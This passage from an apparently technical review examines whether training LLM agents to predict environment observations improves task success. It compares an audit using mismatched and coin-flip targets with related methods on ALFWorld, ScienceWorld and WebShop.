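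| Training | Prediction accuracy | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Failed actions | Looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 63% | 25% |
| True targets | 57% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 19% | 3% |
| Mismatched targets | 27% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14% | 2% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 53% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 20% | 2% |

Training on mismatched targets made the model's predictions much worse than they were without training, but pass@1 still tripled. True targets added 25.8 points to pass@1, mismatched targets added 23.1, and coin flips added 18.9. On pass@64, coin flips did best. Most of the gain therefore didn't require correct information about the environment, though such information seemed to help somewhat on single attempts.

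Che and colleagues found the same pattern with a different training method, in which a copy of the model that was given the next observation guided the predictions. Pass@1 was 29.3% with true targets and 26.7% with mismatched ones.

### What the training changed

The trained agents repeated themselves far less than the original model, and far fewer of their actions failed. Their written reasoning also compared alternative actions more often, in 12.3% of steps with true targets and 12.7% with coin flips, up from 7.7% for the original model. They more often proposed an action and then replaced it, although a manual review confirmed only 40 of 60 steps that the automatic judge had labelled this way.

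Che and colleagues emphasise the broader search for actions, but the drops in failed actions and looping are much larger and probably explain more of the gain. The original model wasted nearly two thirds of its steps on actions that had no effect. All of these habits changed together, so these measurements can't show what caused the higher success rates.

The researchers also compared the versions at 710 fixed points in the game. The ratio of the real next observation's probability to a false one's was about 10,000 times as high after training on true targets as after training on mismatched targets. Yet after reasoning, the two versions chose similar actions.

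In one game, the agent trained on mismatched targets was holding an apple it had to heat. It wrote that heating the apple in the microwave would not work because there was no apple inside, considered the stove, and then tried the microwave anyway. The apple heated up and the agent completed the task. Acting against its stated belief helped the agent because the belief was wrong.

It is less clear why coin flips should improve an agent, since on average they favour no prediction over another. All three trained versions used a small entropy term, which usually rewards varied output and might have encouraged a wider search, but Che and colleagues did not isolate its effect.

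Rewards that depended on the prediction helped somewhat, even with the wrong target. When the researchers shuffled the scores among several predictions about the same situation, pass@1 fell from 37.3% to 28.4% with true targets and from 34.6% to 31.7% with mismatched ones. One possible reason is that a mismatched target is still a real observation from the game, so the reward favours text that resembles the game's output.

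### When the agent has to write its own actions

The advantage of true targets disappeared when the prompt gave only the general form of each command and the agent had to fill in the details. Che and colleagues used only this kind of prompt for ScienceWorld, because it provides no list of available actions.

| Training | ALFWorld pass@1 | ALFWorld pass@64 | ALFWorld failed actions | ScienceWorld prediction accuracy | ScienceWorld pass@64 |
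|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 1.1% | 98% | 37% | 9.5% |
| True targets | 9.0% | 52.9% | 65% | 72% | 11.5% |
| Mismatched targets | 14.5% | 70.8% | 50% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 14.3% | 74.1% | 56% | 34% | 16.0% |

Of the three trained versions, the one that predicted most accurately completed the fewest tasks in both environments. On ALFWorld, its actions also failed more often. The ScienceWorld results are weaker evidence because success was so rare. The highest pass@1 of any version was 1.65%, with true targets.

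Che and colleagues then used coin-flip rewards to train a model that operates websites from screenshots. Pass@64 rose from 34.8% to 39.8% of 201 tasks, a net gain of 10 tasks with an interval from 1 to 19. Pass@1 rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. They did not train a version of this model on true targets, so the result doesn't show whether accurate predictions would have helped more.

### How far the audit reaches

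Che and colleagues' main results come from one model with 7 billion parameters that initially did badly at these tasks. A stronger agent that rarely loops or writes invalid commands would have less to gain from better habits, and knowledge of the environment might then matter more. The tasks also had no explicit penalties. A useless action only used up one of the agent's 30 steps, so the results are weak evidence about decisions where a single error does serious damage.

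The confidence intervals for the success rates account for the choice of tasks but not for differences between training runs, which can be large. The 2.8-point advantage of true over mismatched targets on pass@1 could therefore be partly luck. The much larger gap between the trained versions and the original model is less likely to be luck.

The audit also covers prediction training on its own, whereas the favourable studies mostly combined it with expert examples or task rewards. It shows that those studies needed a stronger control, but not whether their gains would remain with one. Che and colleagues themselves mention an experiment on Rubik's cubes where models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later training.

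Lu and colleagues had already run a similar control in their combined training, with the opposite result.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With true observations | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With shuffled observations | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With random words or word fragments | 69.8% | 60.8% |

Here most of the gain depended on the correct observations. The difference in design may explain this. All four agents were learning from task rewards, which already discourage loops and invalid commands. In Che's experiment, prediction training was the only training, so its gain also included improvements that task rewards might have brought.

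The control with random text is weaker than it looks. Lu and colleagues used a loss that gives little weight to words to which the model assigns a very low probability, so that training would not focus on unpredictable details such as product codes. If the model gives a word a probability of p, the correction is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is almost zero for random text. That agent would therefore have learned little except from the task rewards. The shuffled observations are a fairer test because they are ordinary text from the environment.

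The choice of loss also mattered for true observations. With the standard loss, success fell to 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, lower than with task rewards alone.

### Predicting only what a decision needs

An observation may be long and mostly irrelevant to the task. Opening a cabinet can reveal many unrelated objects, while heating a mug may produce one short sentence that matters a lot. This is a form of the objective mismatch that Lambert and colleagues described. Some researchers have responded by changing what the agent learns to predict.

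In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, published a few months before the audit, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the agent help choose what it trained on. At each point, the agent wrote three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could affect its next action. A program searched past games for relevant evidence, and a larger model used this evidence to write a short explanation of how the environment worked. The agent then trained on the explanation.

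Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, trained the agent to predict only parts of the real observation. They divided the observation into parts, which were either sentences or sections of a web page. For each part, they calculated how likely the agent's actual next response would have been if the agent had seen only that part. The agent learned to predict the parts that scored clearly above average.

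In the table, all agents also learned from task rewards. The question-answering tasks require several searches.

| Experiment | Task | No prediction training | Whole observation | Selected content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 7B model | ALFWorld | 84.6% | 86.7% | 90.1% |
| Cai and colleagues, 7B model | WebShop | 70.6% | 73.2% | 76.6% |
| Ran and colleagues, 8B model | Questions | 35.8% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
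| Ran and colleagues, 1.7B model | Questions | 18.9% | 17.7% | 22.1% |

Predicting selected content did best in every row, and predicting the whole observation was sometimes worse than no prediction training. But some of the differences depend on a few answers. Nearly half of the 1.7B model's gain from predicting selected content comes from a set of only 125 questions, on which the agent answered 31 correctly instead of 24.

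Neither group's main experiments include the controls needed to address the audit. Cai and colleagues did test several alternatives on a 1.5B model before any training on task rewards. The model's ALFWorld success rate was 12.0% without prediction training, 14.8% with general reasoning about the action, 20.8% with lessons written from the same evidence, and 24.7% with the full method. The full method also outperformed predicting whole observations when both were trained on the same amount of text. But the researchers did not shuffle the explanations between situations, so explanations that didn't match the situation might have helped just as much. In a small sample, human reviewers judged only 70% of the explanations factually correct.

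When Ran and colleagues removed only the selection step from their method, the 1.7B model's score on the questions fell from 22.1% to 20.3%. They did not test a random selection of the same length, so the benefit may have come from predicting less text instead of more relevant text. The score they use to select content also measures which content supports the response the agent gave, whether or not that response was right. If an agent misreads a page, the method may select the content that misled it.

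### Valuing the predicted state

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, connected predictions to decisions more directly. They used a separate network to predict observations and another, called a critic, to estimate the agent's chance of eventually completing the task from any state. An action's value is the average of that chance over the states the action might lead to. The researchers approximated this average with a single predicted state.

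They first tested whether such values could improve an agent's choices without training it further. At each step in ALFWorld, the agent proposed four actions, and a simple rule picked one.

| How the action was picked | Success |
|---|---|
| Most common of the four proposals | 56.9% |
| Critic, with predictions from an untrained model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with predictions from a trained model | 66.4% |
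| Critic, with the real next states | 70.4% |

Better information about the next state led to better choices at every step. With trained predictions, the critic gained 9.5 points. It achieved about half of that gain with an untrained predictor, and training the predictor added the rest.

Gao and colleagues then trained the agent to prefer the actions with the highest values, so that it could later act without the predictor or the critic. One round of this training, with no task reward, raised its success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%. As a control, they trained the agent on the same data for the same number of updates, but to prefer its own most common proposal. Its success rate barely changed, at 56.9%. This control has a similar purpose to Che's and rules out extra training alone as the explanation for the gain.

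In the full method, the agent also learned from task rewards, and the values helped train both the critic and the agent. In the initial tests, the critic ranked pairs of actions correctly only 57% of the time, but 71% when the difference in value was large. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the kinds of comparison that had recently agreed with real outcomes. They checked this agreement by replaying parts of each game with a different action, which also gave the agent more varied experience. The table shows the effects separately.

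| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| With replayed games | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| With replayed games and direct estimates of each action's value | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| With replayed games and values of predicted states | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| As above, but without updating the predictor | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| Full method | 87.5% | 52.9% |
| Lu's method: predicting whole observations | 85.4% | 35.6% |

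The replayed games alone account for much of the gain on ALFWorld. Estimating each action's value directly, without predicting an observation, did nearly as well as estimating the value of predicted states. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning which actions lead to success. The full method did better still on ScienceWorld, but Gao and colleagues did not test a full version that used direct estimates. It is therefore unclear how much of that result depended on predicted observations.

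The version without updates comes closest to testing whether accurate predictions matter. As the agent improved, it reached new situations, and on ScienceWorld the fixed predictor became less accurate. The benefit over replayed games alone disappeared in both environments. This fits the audit, because the two designs use predictions differently. Gao's training compares the predicted results of the available actions, so an error can directly change what the agent learns to do. In Che's experiment, nothing in the training connected the predictions to the choice of action.

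The versions with a fixed predictor and with Lu's method had only one run each, and even the averages over three runs are uncertain. With task rewards only, scores on ALFWorld ranged from 52% to 70% across the three runs. All of these agents used a 4-billion-parameter model in environments where the same actions always have the same results. The full method needed about three to four times as many GPU-hours per round as training on task rewards alone.
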